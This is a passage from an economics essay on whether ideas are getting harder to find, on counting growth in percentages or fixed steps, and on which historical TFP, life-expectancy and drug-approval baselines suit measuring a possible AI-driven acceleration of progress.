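Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less between firms. If a retailer invents a better way to run warehouses and its competitors copy it, the whole industry becomes more productive. If the retailer keeps the method to itself, it still gets its patent and grows, but the industry gains much less. They cite Akcigit and Ates, who found that the spread of knowledge between American firms has declined since 1980. They also note that the share of breakthrough patents held by firms with over 10,000 employees recovered from 59% in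 the 1990s to about 70%, which might mean that large firms have become better at excluding rivals.

*Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) connects the slowdown to weaker competition and rising market concentration. Firms innovate partly to escape close rivals, so a firm with no close rival has less reason to innovate. But American companies have spent more on research as concentration has risen. Weaker incentives alone therefore can't explain why the additional spending produced so little growth, and a slower spread of ideas fits the facts better.

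Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, propose almost the opposite cause, that technological rivalry has become fiercer. They matched R&D surveys with about 670,000 yearly records of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018, and compared each plant's TFP with its company's research spending a year earlier. In the early years, doubling R&D was associated with about 0.7% higher TFP. By 2008–18, the figure was 1.3%. They got the same figures using only the changes in research spending predicted by tax credits, which makes it less likely that the link arose because firms spent more on research when they expected to do well.

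Assuming research loses 15% of its value each year, the revenue a firm gained from each additional dollar's worth of accumulated research rose even faster, from 8.8 cents a year to 23.5 cents. Firms would normally respond to such high returns by doing more research until the returns fell. Ando and colleagues looked for something that might have held firms back, but interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had both fallen, and they found no sign that hiring researchers or adjusting budgets had become harder. They conclude that research must be losing its value faster because rivals replace products sooner. In support, they show that firms spend less on research when their rivals spend more, and that this effect has grown. From the size of this effect, they estimate that research lost at least 12% of its value a year in 1977–91 and 31% in 2008–18.

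Faster obsolescence could make research look less productive without any shortage of ideas. Keeping $100 million of useful accumulated research at that level would once have cost a company $12 million a year, and would now cost $31 million. Crop researchers similarly have to do maintenance breeding. A new product can also be worth far more to its inventor than to the economy. If a phone that is 10% better takes the whole market from a rival, the inventor gains all the sales even though customers get a phone that is only 10% better.

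The argument has gaps. Replacing products faster with better ones should by itself speed up growth, and Ando and colleagues rely on a separate theoretical model to argue that rising obsolescence can slow it for a time. Their estimates of obsolescence rates are rough, with standard errors of about 6 and 8 percentage points, and the data cover only manufacturing. They also calculate TFP from plants' revenue, so a firm that uses research to charge higher prices will also appear more productive.

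Much of the apparent conflict with Bloom and colleagues arises because the studies measure different things. Suppose a company triples its research staff from 100 to 300 and the productivity gain from a 1% increase in staff doubles. A 1% increase once meant one more researcher and now means three, so each additional researcher raises productivity by only two thirds as much, in percentage terms, as before. If the company's sales have quadrupled in the meantime, that researcher still earns it more money than before. This also answers Ando and colleagues' argument that managers would have cut research if its productivity had fallen.

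Several other causes would lower growth without making ideas scarcer.

- Research may be in the wrong firms. Lehr models obstacles that keep some firms from doing as much research as they should, using patents and accounts of listed American companies. If the total supply of research is fixed, obstacles that affect every firm equally do no harm, but uneven ones leave too much research in firms where it achieves little.
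- Established companies may do research mainly to protect their market position. Bloom and colleagues mention this "defensive" R&D as a possible cause of their result.
- Ideas may be harder to turn into sales, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues.
- Production may have moved abroad. Fort and colleagues count sales only from American premises, so they miss some of the gains when a firm designs a product at home and makes it elsewhere.

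These explanations fit recent decades better than the whole record. American research productivity had already fallen about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, before most of the changes in competition, rivalry and the spread of ideas that they depend on. Nintil notes that the economy-wide trend has looked much the same since the 1930s, and suggests that research may always have needed ever-larger inputs to make steady progress. Transistor counts record what chip engineers have managed to build, so poor sales or a slow spread of ideas can't easily explain why each doubling took more researchers than the last. Fishing out is more likely to be the main cause of the long decline, with duplication adding to it. The institutional causes may still explain a good part of the slow growth since the early 2000s.

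### What each cause predicts for AI researchers

| Cause | What drives it | Does it apply to AI researchers? | Likely result of much more AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing out | Progress already made | Yes | A burst of progress that slows as technology advances |
| Burden of knowledge | Progress already made, and the limits of human learning | Mostly not | More progress than human experience suggests |
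| Duplication | The number of researchers working at once | Yes, perhaps more strongly | Less than proportional progress from the start |
| Less able recruits | The share of workers doing research | No | No loss of quality as numbers grow |
| Too little equipment | Investment in laboratories and instruments | Yes | Small gains where experiments are the limit |
| Slower spread of ideas, obsolescence, misplaced research | Institutions and markets | Yes, unless institutions change | More inventions but little additional growth |

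Fishing out and duplication would both make AI researchers less effective, but at different times. Duplication takes effect as soon as research effort rises, and its effect stays constant if effort does. Fishing out has little effect at first but grows as discoveries accumulate. Rapid progress in the first year of an AI expansion could therefore slow even if the number of AI researchers stays the same.

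The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* contrasts the policies that follow from the two main views. If Bloom and colleagues are right that each researcher achieves less, the remedy is to add researchers, and AI can supply them in enormous numbers. If Fort and colleagues are right, the bottleneck may be elsewhere, and AI researchers could produce many more patents without making the economy grow much faster. The Group employs Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, so it is not neutral. But the distinction matters for measuring progress, because if institutions are the main obstacle, AI could produce a century's worth of inventions in a decade while TFP grew by far less than a century's worth.

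## Counting progress in percentages or in fixed steps

Economists have proposed fishing out, duplication and other causes to explain the fall in percentage growth per researcher. This measure follows from Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as a constant percentage gain. Progress can also come in fixed steps, with each year adding about the same number of bushels per acre or years of life expectancy. Fixed steps make a straight line on a chart, but the percentage growth rate falls every year because the same step is a smaller share of a larger total.

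Clancy uses American corn in a review for the OECD to show why the choice matters. Between 1980 and 2008 yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 to about 150, so annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. The country's total agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and by the end it was producing a third less percentage growth each year but about as many extra bushels per acre as before.

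When Guzey and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they focus on exponential growth because it underlies the rise in living standards. They added that straight-line growth strengthens their case, because if even fixed steps take more and more researchers, constant percentage growth must be getting harder too. They are right about exponential growth, but their reply leaves open whether each researcher now adds fewer bushels or transistors than before.

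### Recounting crops and chips

A year's gain in bushels is the percentage gain multiplied by the yield, so switching from percentages to bushels raises measured research productivity by the same factor as the yield has risen. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table assumes that each crop's yield doubled over the shorter period that Bloom's research data cover, 1969 to 2009, and uses the research totals that include crop protection.

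| Technology | Percentage growth per researcher | Bushels, pounds or transistors added per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 12-fold fall | 6-fold fall |
| Soybeans | 5.8-fold fall | 2.9-fold fall |
| Wheat | 3.8-fold fall | 1.9-fold fall |
| Cotton | 1.7-fold rise | 3.4-fold rise |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold fall | 165,000-fold rise |

Counting crop progress in fixed steps instead of percentages halves the decline in research productivity but does not reverse it. Corn research became less productive even when measured in bushels, because the number of corn researchers rose to 5.3 times its earlier level while the yearly gain in bushels hardly changed. Clancy's example gives a different result because it uses research on all of American agriculture, and that research grew much less than corn research did.

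Research productivity in chipmaking fell if progress is measured as percentage growth in transistors per chip, but rose if it is measured as the number of transistors added. At one doubling every two years, transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the percentage growth rate was constant, the number added each year also rose about three-million-fold. There were 18 times as many researchers by the end, so each added about 165,000 times as many transistors per year. Guzey and colleagues put the figure at about 64,000, which would follow from a doubling time roughly seven weeks longer than two years.

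The chart of transistor counts can't show whether percentages or fixed steps are the right unit. Guzey and colleagues point out that the curve looks the same whether ideas arrive at a steady pace and each adds a fixed percentage, or ideas arrive ever faster and each adds a fixed number of transistors.

Whether the choice of unit matters depends on the exponent β in the idea production function. Leaving duplication aside, percentage growth per researcher changes in proportion to A^(−β), and the fixed-step gain per researcher in proportion to A^(1−β). As A rises, the first falls if β is above 0 and the second falls only if β is above 1, so the choice of unit reverses the trend only if β is between 0 and 1. Bloom's estimate for chips, 0.2, is in that range, but the estimates for corn (4.5) and the whole economy (3.1) are far above it. Guzey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a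 suitable definition of an idea can produce any result, unless they also allow more unusual units than these two.

For medicine, Bloom's team counted years of life saved, a fixed step, although they had used percentages for chips and crops. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to match the historical trend makes the output of ideas look constant, so measured productivity depends only on the number of researchers. Using percentages of life expectancy instead, they calculate a 1.9-fold fall in research productivity. If each extra year of life takes several times as many ideas as the last, they find that productivity rises 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. They defend this third unit by arguing that the risk of dying climbs steeply with age, so later years are harder to add. But this unit builds the growing difficulty into the definition of an idea, so the difficulty no longer shows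 up in the productivity figures.

### Does the economy grow in fixed steps?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that TFP itself rises in fixed steps. He used Fernald's estimates for American business since 1947 and those of Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat for 23 countries since 1890. With American TFP in 1947 set to 1, he found that it rose by about 0.0245 every year up to 2019. That step amounted to about 2.5% growth at the start, but only half that after forty years, when TFP had doubled. On this view, productivity in the United States did not slow down after the 1970s, and economists saw a slowdown only because they expected a constant percentage.

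Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, a period both fitted equally well, and extended them to 2019. The straight line stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential curve ended far too high. He also made rolling ten-year forecasts for the 23 countries, updating the trends as each year's data arrived. The exponential curve's typical error was 30% to 60% larger on average, and the straight line did better in every country. TFP in Taiwan, a famous case of rapid growth, also followed a straight line.

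The steps did change size on rare occasions. If American TFP in 1890 is set to 1, it rose by 0.017 a year until about 1933 and by 0.057 a year afterwards, as factories and households took up electricity. Using British GDP per person as a rough substitute for TFP, Philippon found earlier breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. He suggests that growth is additive within a technological era, and that each year there is perhaps a 0.5% to 1% chance that a new era begins. The size of the new era's steps would depend on the level of technology already reached. Over several centuries, this model also produces accelerating growth.

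That concession bears on a critique reported by a commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread. According to the critique, exponentials fit better over longer periods, and the straight line does better on recent data mainly because of how each model treats random fluctuations. Philippon's figures give this some support. Yearly swings in TFP have stayed about the same size in absolute terms since 1890, while swings in the growth rate have shrunk, which favours a model with fixed-size fluctuations whatever the shape of the trend. But the treatment of fluctuations can't be the whole explanation, because his forecast errors compare predicted and actual levels, and the exponential forecasts were too high.

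*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the two models more formally. It gives the exponential model a 90% chance of being right in 1890, then revises the odds according to how well each model predicted TFP ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960. After that the additive model pulled ahead, and by 2022 its probability was close to 100%. Professional forecasters' long-range productivity forecasts also fitted the additive model. Ireland was an exception, probably because of quirks in its GDP figures, and the result for China was unclear.

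A weight near 100% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison included only two models. Jones and colleagues accept that they could not reject a model in which TFP curves upward more gently than it would under constant percentage growth. A later version makes the narrower claim that American TFP growth is "conditionally additive", and Jones and colleagues describe the series for other countries only as consistent with that. The result also depends on how TFP is defined. The steps shrink slightly over time when Philippon removes the contribution of better-educated workers, but grow slightly when he instead leaves education in and expresses technology as a multiplier on labour alone.

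Research productivity falls even when progress is counted in fixed steps. If TFP rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows 23-fold, as it did between the 1930s and the 2000s, then the TFP added per researcher falls 23-fold. That is less than the 41-fold fall measured in percentages, but still large enough to support the same conclusion. Philippon acknowledges that the additive model does not necessarily solve the puzzle. Jones and colleagues leave out research spending because it covers only part of innovation and is mostly missing before the Second World War. From TFP alone they infer that today's level of technology neither helps nor hinders the next step, which means a β of about 1. That inference holds only if research effort has been roughly flat, and it has not been on Bloom's measure.

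### Which unit suits which field

There is a good case for measuring progress in chips in percentages. Slate Star Codex reports an argument by Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, that a new material which makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets engineers fit 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. The discovery improves every transistor at once, so its effect scales with the number already there. Measuring progress by the number of transistors added would imply that today's engineers are roughly 100,000 times better at producing ideas than those of 1971, which is hard to believe.

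The opposing view is that nobody should have expected the percentage to stay constant. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found it odd to treat exponential growth as the rule when chips had already become about 32 million times denser. An early draft of Bloom's study found that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two did, which did not surprise the commentator. The commentator fairly objects to the word "harder" but does not dispute the measurement. Philippon places Moore's law between the two models, better than linear but worse than exponential, and a β of 0.2 is consistent with that.

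Fixed steps suit crops better. Yields of all four crops have risen roughly in a straight line, and a bushel feeds the same number of people whether the field produces 50 bushels or 150. Some crop research still produces percentage gains, since a pesticide that saves a tenth of the harvest saves more bushels on a high-yielding field. Years of life are the obvious unit for health, and the highest national life expectancy for women has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840. American life expectancy has risen less steadily, by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and 1.8 since 1950.

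The choice is hardest for the whole economy. Percentages match how people value income, since an extra $1,000 a year means much more to someone earning $10,000 than to someone earning $100,000. But steady percentage growth also requires every improvement to enlarge all later ones, and Philippon doubts that most do. A better microscope helps chemists find new molecules that improve health, but those molecules lead to no further gains unless they help to build better microscopes. He also imagines the American productivity boom of the 1930s arriving twenty years early. Under exponential growth, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour would be double. Under additive growth, TFP would be about 10% higher, which he finds far more believable. He thinks the feedback that exponential growth needs is all but impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution", so his case for fixed steps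 covers the economy so far, and AI systems that improve AI research could be the exception.

### A century's worth in each unit

Crop yields doubled in 55 years. If the same percentage growth continues for another century, they will rise 3.5-fold (2 to the power of 100/55). If yields instead rise by the same amount each year, the century will add 1.8 times the gain of those 55 years, taking them from 2 to 3.8 times their original level, a 1.9-fold rise. The table makes the same comparison for chips and for TFP. The TFP projections start from 2019 and use either Philippon's average of 1.45% a year or his constant step.

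| Measure | Rise over a century at a constant percentage | Rise over a century in constant steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crop yields | 3.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| US TFP | 4.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Transistors per chip, doubling every two years | About a quadrillion-fold | About 30-fold |

Neither figure for chips is a sensible forecast. The first takes no account of physical limits, and the second would require the industry's yearly gains, which have always grown, to suddenly stop growing. For TFP, the choice of model matters within a working life. Philippon calculates that, with population constant, American GDP would rise 2-fold between 2020 and 2060 on the exponential model and 1.6-fold on the additive one.

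Fixed steps do not compound, so fitting a century of them into a decade takes exactly ten times the usual yearly step. Crop yields would have to grow by an average of 6.7% a year for ten years to achieve the 1.9-fold rise that counts as a century of progress in fixed steps, and by 13.4% a year to achieve the 3.5-fold rise that counts as one in percentages. A forecaster who counts in steps can therefore announce a century of progress when annual growth is roughly half what a forecaster who counts in percentages would require.

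In the additive model, such a decade would mean a tenfold increase in the yearly step, larger than the roughly fourfold increase around 1830 or the increase of a little over threefold around 1930. It would also be much easier to notice. Philippon estimates that a statistician watching the British figures would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850, because the new step was still small. On the scale where American TFP in 1890 equals 1, a tenfold step today would be about 0.57 a year, around five times the normal yearly fluctuation, and would stand out within a year or two if TFP captured it at all.

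## The twentieth-century rate and the recent rate as baselines

Besides choosing between percentages and fixed steps as the unit of progress, a forecaster has to choose which years to average. For something that grows in percentages, the twentieth-century rate is the constant yearly growth that would have produced the rise between the first and last year of a stated century. If TFP quadrupled in a hundred years, the rate was 1.4% a year. For something that grows in fixed steps, the rate is the total gain divided by 100. The recent rate is calculated the same way over a shorter window that ends near the present.

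"The last century" could mean 1900 to 2000 or 1925 to 2025, and "recent" could mean the last five years or the last thirty. Growth has varied so much that the choice of period changes the baseline considerably, as does the choice of country.

### American and European growth since 1890

*The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) compares TFP growth in the United States and the countries that now make up the euro area.

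| Period | United States, TFP growth per year | Euro area, TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1913 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1913–1950 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 1950–1975 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 1975–1995 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1995–2005 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 2005–2022 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Whole period | 1.6% | 1.5% |

American TFP surged in 1913–50 as electricity, the combustion engine and mass production spread. Two wars and the Depression kept Europe from sharing in the surge, but European countries caught up after 1950 by adopting technologies that American firms already used. American TFP grew almost three times as fast as European TFP in 1913–50 and half as fast in the next 25 years, yet the long-run averages are nearly equal. The European average includes decades of catching up, which a region can do only while it is behind, so the American average is a better guide to how fast productivity grew in the leading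 economy.

*GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) reports similar waves in Britain and Japan. Britain had the highest TFP before the First World War but lost its lead to the United States. Its TFP then grew steadily from the 1950s to the late 1990s. Japan's main wave came after the Second World War. Since the mid-2000s, TFP growth in all four economies has been very low compared with any earlier period except the world wars.

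In some countries the recent rate is below zero. In *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) found that TFP growth between 2007 and 2019 was barely positive in the United States and Germany and negative in Britain and France. Their figures cover the market economy, which excludes government, education, health and real estate. The recent rate can't serve as a baseline for Britain and France, because ten times a negative rate is a faster decline.

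The century-long average is steadier, but it also changes. If we assume steady growth within each of Bergeaud's periods, American TFP grew by about 1.7% a year in the century ending in 1990, 1.8% in the century ending in 2000 and 1.6% in the century ending in 2022. If growth stays at 0.6%, the average for the century ending in 2050 will be only 1.1%, because it will exclude the fast years before 1950. A century of progress would then mean a 3-fold rise in TFP, down from 4.9-fold in the century ending in 2022.

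### The size of a century

The next table shows how much growth several of these averages would produce over a century. For the Gordon row, Daily Quiddity's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the* (2016), a blog post about Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, gives TFP growth of 1.89% a year in 1920–70, 0.57% in 1970–94, 1.03% in 1994–2004 and 0.4% in 2004–14. These rates average 1.3% a year over the whole period. The other columns are calculated from the rounded rates.

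| Baseline | TFP growth per year | Rise over a century | Yearly growth needed to fit that rise into ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1900–2000 (Bergeaud) | 1.8% | 6.0-fold | 19.5% |
| United States, 1922–2022 (Bergeaud) | 1.6% | 4.9-fold | 17.2% |
| Euro area, 1890–2022 (Bergeaud) | 1.5% | 4.4-fold | 16.1% |
| United States, 1920–2014 (Gordon) | 1.3% | 3.6-fold | 13.8% |
| United States, 1987–2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 0.9% | 2.4-fold | 9.4% |
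| United States, 2007–2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 0.7% | 2.0-fold | 7.2% |
| United States, 2005–2022 (Bergeaud) | 0.6% | 1.8-fold | 6.2% |
| Euro area, 2005–2022 (Bergeaud) | 0.4% | 1.5-fold | 4.1% |

Productivity at the end of the fast decade differs more than threefold depending on whether the baseline is the American growth rate for 1900–2000 or for 2005–22. The recent rate also depends on when the forecast is made. If "recent" means the latest business cycle, Bureau of Labor Statistics figures would have put the rate at 1.3% a year in 2007, 0.6% in 2019 and 1.0% in 2025. A century of growth at those rates would multiply productivity by 3.6, 1.8 and 2.7 respectively.

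The sources also define TFP differently. Bergeaud counts only physical capital and hours of work as inputs, so a better-educated workforce raises his estimate of TFP, while Gordon subtracts the effect of education. Bergeaud and his colleagues estimate that rising education added 0.42 percentage points a year to American TFP growth in 1913–50, 0.38 in 1950–74 and 0.34 in 1974–90. These contributions are large enough to account for the gap between Bergeaud's 1.6% and Gordon's 1.3%.

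The Bureau of Labor Statistics also removes the effect of changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce, and it treats the knowledge from firms' past research as a kind of capital, so growth in that knowledge counts as an input rather than as progress. Its figures for 2019–25 imply that these two adjustments lower measured TFP growth by roughly 0.3 and 0.25 percentage points a year. Adding both back would raise its growth rate from 1.0% to a little over 1.5%, almost the same as Bergeaud's long-run average. However, the official figure covers only private business, where measured productivity usually grows faster than in the whole economy.

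The ratio of a historical average from one source to a recent rate from another therefore reflects a difference in definitions as well as a change in growth. Bergeaud uses one definition throughout, and in his figures the American average since 1890 is about 2.7 times the rate for 2005–22.

### Years of life and new drugs

Life expectancy rises linearly, so a century's gain is ten times the gain per decade. That is 38 years at the American pace of 1900–1950 (3.8 years per decade) and 18 years at the pace since 1950 (1.8 per decade). The two halves of the twentieth century average 2.8 years per decade, which gives 28 years. These gains would raise American life expectancy from 78.7 years in 2015 to about 117, 97 and 107 years, respectively.

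Other rich countries followed different paths. The table uses life expectancies for selected years from Gordon (2018), *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*.

| Country or region | Years gained per decade, 1961–80 | Years gained per decade, 1980–2000 | Years gained per decade, 2000–15 | Century's worth at the 2000–15 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 14 years |
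| Western Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 25 years |
| Canada | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 19 years |
| Japan | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 18 years |

Progress slowed in the United States while it sped up in Western Europe, although doctors in both places could draw on the same medical research. Gordon attributes part of the American slowdown to rising death rates among less educated white people, which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton trace to drugs, alcohol and suicide. Among white Americans aged 50 to 54 with no more than a high school education, the death rate rose by 1.6% a year between 1999 and 2015. In the same age group in ten European countries, the death rate fell by 2.1% a year.

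A baseline for medical progress should probably not include such causes, since the changes did not come mainly from new treatments. A better baseline is the steady rise in the highest national life expectancy for women, which is 24 years per century and hardly differs between the long average and the recent one. The choice between 38 years and 18 comes more from American history than from the history of medicine. Americans gained years faster than the leading countries did in the early twentieth century, and more slowly since 1950.

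For new drugs, the recent rate is higher than the twentieth-century rate. At the 20 to 30 approvals a year that were usual until around 2010, a century's worth is 2,000 to 3,000 drugs. At the average of about 47 a year since 2016, it is about 4,700. A decade that brought 3,000 new drugs would therefore contain at least a century of progress at the older rate and about 64 years at the recent one. The difference in counts overstates the difference in benefit, since many of the recent drugs treat rare diseases. Any twentieth-century rate for drugs is also incomplete, because the long series that Scannell and his colleagues assembled starts in 1950. Computer chips have no rate for the whole century either, since the record of transistor counts starts in 1971.

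### The case for a long average

People who read about a century of progress in a decade usually imagine a list of achievements, and MacAskill and Moorhouse encourage this with their sped-up replay of 1925 to 2025. A baseline covering those hundred years matches what readers imagine. A baseline from 2005–22 would let a forecaster declare a century of progress after productivity had risen only 1.8-fold, about as much as in the 25 fastest years of the American record.

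Averaging over a century also evens out booms and slumps. American TFP growth ranged from 0.6% to 2.5% a year across Bergeaud's periods, but the hundred-year averages ending in 1990, 2000 and 2022 all fall between 1.6% and 1.8%. American GDP per person has been steadier than TFP, staying close to a trend of about 2.1% a year since 1890, through the Depression, two world wars and the slowdown after the 1970s. A forecaster who measures progress by GDP per person therefore has a stronger reason to use the long average than one who measures it by TFP.

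*Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon 2016) argues that measured growth understates the early gains more than the later ones. GDP largely misses the benefits of clean running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant deaths, and the official price index did not cover cars before 1936. Official statisticians now adjust prices for improvements in the quality of cars and computers. Correcting the older figures would raise the twentieth-century rate and widen its gap with the recent one. So the twentieth century may well have changed life more than a 4.9-fold rise in TFP suggests.

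But the list of the century's inventions matches the century's growth rate less closely than it seems to, because inventions can take decades to raise productivity. Gordon credits the fast growth after 1920 to "great inventions" that clustered in the late nineteenth century, chiefly electricity and the combustion engine. Bergeaud and colleagues note that about fifty years passed between the first practical dynamo in 1867 and the time American factories began converting to electric power in earnest. The TFP growth of 1925–2025 therefore includes much of the benefit from inventions made before 1925, and little of the benefit from those made after about 2000.

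### Gains that happen only once

Education is the strongest example of a gain that can't recur. The average American had about 4 years of schooling at the end of the nineteenth century and about 13 by 2010. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that each extra year of schooling raised TFP by 4.9%, so the nine extra years raised it by about 44%. They think 13 years is probably the maximum and that further gains of this kind "belong to the past" for the United States, Britain and Japan. Better teaching or training during working life might still help, but another nine years in school would take up much of an adult's working life.

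Removing about 0.4 points a year for education lowers Bergeaud's century average from 1.6% to 1.2%, and a century's worth of progress from 4.9-fold to 3.3-fold. A forecaster who wants a baseline for technology alone has good reason to make this adjustment, because rising education is not an invention and AI would not repeat it.

Life expectancy contains a similar gain. Gordon reports that 22% of American infants died in 1890 and fewer than 1% did in recent decades. If people who survive infancy live to 58 on average, life expectancy at birth is about 45 when 22% of babies die in their first year and about 57 when 1% do. In this example, the fall in infant deaths adds 12 years, and saving the last 1% would add only about seven months. Much of the gain of 3.8 years per decade before 1950 came from fewer infant deaths, so 38 years, the same rate over a century, is a poor estimate of what medicine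 could normally add in the coming century.

The argument is weaker for inventions, because every invention happens only once and removing all the past ones would leave a baseline close to zero. The past average still describes the future if new inventions of similar size keep arriving. Electricity is one example, since cities can install electric light only once. Gordon makes the same point about offices, which replaced paper with computers in the 1990s and then changed little. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that electricity added another 31% to American TFP between 1913 and 2010, or a little under 0.3 points a year. Taking that out as well would leave about 0.9%.

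Gordon argues that the cluster of inventions behind the growth of 1870–1970 was unique in human history, while other economists expect digital technology to bring another large wave of growth. Bergeaud and colleagues consider both outcomes credible, and their projections for American TFP growth up to 2100 run from 0.6% to 1.4% a year. They are cautious partly because education, newer equipment, electricity and computers together account for at most half of the twentieth century's waves of TFP growth.

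Extending the twentieth-century rate forward also requires an assumption about future research effort, because the United States achieved its average while research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s.

### The pace people are used to

If a baseline is meant to show how much harder the coming decade will be to manage, the recent rate is the natural choice, because people and institutions are adapted to it. Someone who began work in 2005 has spent a whole career in an economy whose TFP grew by well under 1% a year on most estimates. Ten times the growth of the 1940s would feel stranger to people who have known only the growth of the 2010s than to people who lived through the 1940s.

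The choice of baseline matters for drug approval. The FDA now approves about 47 novel drugs a year and has the staff and procedures to do so. If that rate rose tenfold, the agency would have to plan for 470 approvals a year. If it instead planned for ten times the late twentieth-century rate, or 200 to 300 approvals a year, it would underestimate how many more reviewers it needs.

The adaptation argument has limits because people do not experience an economy-wide average. Gordon argues that since 1970 progress has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information, while food, clothing, housing, transport and working conditions have changed more slowly. On his account, people are used to replacing their phones every few years but not to big changes in how they travel or heat their homes. The same multiple of a recent average might therefore be easy to absorb as better software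 but disruptive as new kinds of housing or medicine.

Many institutions are also older than the recent period. The FDA and the American pension system date from before 1940 and operated through the fastest productivity growth on record. That is some evidence that they can cope with a faster pace than the recent one, but not that they can cope with ten times the recent pace.

### Noise, a weak decade and early gains from AI

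Short windows give unreliable averages. Suppose the true growth rate is 1% a year, but growth in a single year typically differs from that by 1.5 percentage points, independently of other years. A ten-year average would then typically be off by about 0.5 points, and a hundred-year average by 0.15. An error of 0.5 points either way would put estimated growth over a century anywhere from 1.6-fold to 4.4-fold, nearly the whole range between the recent and twentieth-century rates.

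The latest American figures show how quickly the recent rate can change. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put TFP growth at an annual rate of 3.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and −0.3% in the second quarter of 2026. TFP rose by 1.1% over those four quarters, but the bank's economists found that it fell by 0.4% after adjusting for firms' more intensive use of workers and machines. Growth in output per hour in the European Union has swung similarly, from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025 on early estimates in the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026).

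Statisticians also revise the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that TFP in American private business grew by 1.3% in 2024. In December 2025 the Bureau's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised this to 1.5%, and the March 2026 release raised it to 1.6%. Over a century, growth of 1.3% a year multiplies TFP by 3.6, and growth of 1.6% multiplies it by 4.9. A single year is a poor basis for a century-long forecast, but it still has a fifth of the weight in a five-year window.

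One partial remedy is to start and end the window at similar points in the business cycle. Gordon measures growth between years with roughly the same unemployment rate (5.2% in 1920, 5.0% in 1970, 4.6% in 2006 and 4.7% at the end of 2016), so that recessions do not pull down the averages.

The weak 2010s may have been unusual, and if the financial crisis of 2008 caused the slowdown, the decade is a bad guide to the normal pace. Fernald and colleagues considered this explanation but gave more weight to a slowdown in the underlying trend, because American TFP growth had slowed several years before the recession. They argue that computers and the internet gave productivity a temporary boost, and that growth was slow once that boost ended in the mid-2000s. But economists can misjudge which years are the exception. In 2016 Gordon left out the boom of 1994–2004 as unlikely to recur, averaged the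 slower years around it and forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year until 2040. In private business outside farming it grew by 2.2% a year between 2019 and 2025. His forecast was for the whole economy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but growth has so far been stronger than he expected.

Output per hour at American businesses grew by 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2022 and by 2.5% a year from 2023 to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). AI may be part of the reason for the faster growth. The OECD (2026) suggests that AI may already have supported the productivity gains that 29 of its member countries made in 2024. TFP growth has risen much less, perhaps because spending on data centres and equipment counts as capital, which raises output per hour without raising TFP.

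The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth and estimates the probability of each at any date. At the end of 2025, the probability that the United States was in a high-growth period was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. The paper also ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the internet boom was already under way. The probabilities were rising but still inconclusive, and output per hour gave the stronger signal then too. A forecaster in 2026 therefore can't know whether the last three years are noise or the start of a period of faster growth.

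If AI has already raised growth, a baseline that includes those years will make later AI gains look smaller. Suppose AI caused the whole rise in official TFP growth from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 1.0% in 2019–25. A forecaster who used 1.0% as the baseline would then count growth of 10% a year as a tenfold acceleration, although it would be nearly 17 times the pace before AI. AI is unlikely to have caused the whole rise, since the second period includes the pandemic and few firms used generative AI before 2023.

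Ending the window in 2019 excludes the AI years, but the weak 2010s then dominate the average unless the window starts much earlier. The official figures average about 0.9% a year over both 1987–2019 and 1987–2025, so the weak decade and the years since have little effect on a window of three decades. In Bergeaud's series, which uses the same definition for the long and recent averages, American TFP grew by about 1.0% a year between 1975 and 2022. At that rate, TFP would rise 2.7-fold in a century, compared with 4.9-fold at the 1922–2022 average.

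## The per-researcher rate and the path without AI as baselines

The growth rates of the past century came from an expanding research workforce, so multiplying them by ten does not show how much research the faster pace would take. Two other baselines, the per-researcher rate and the path without AI, account for research effort.

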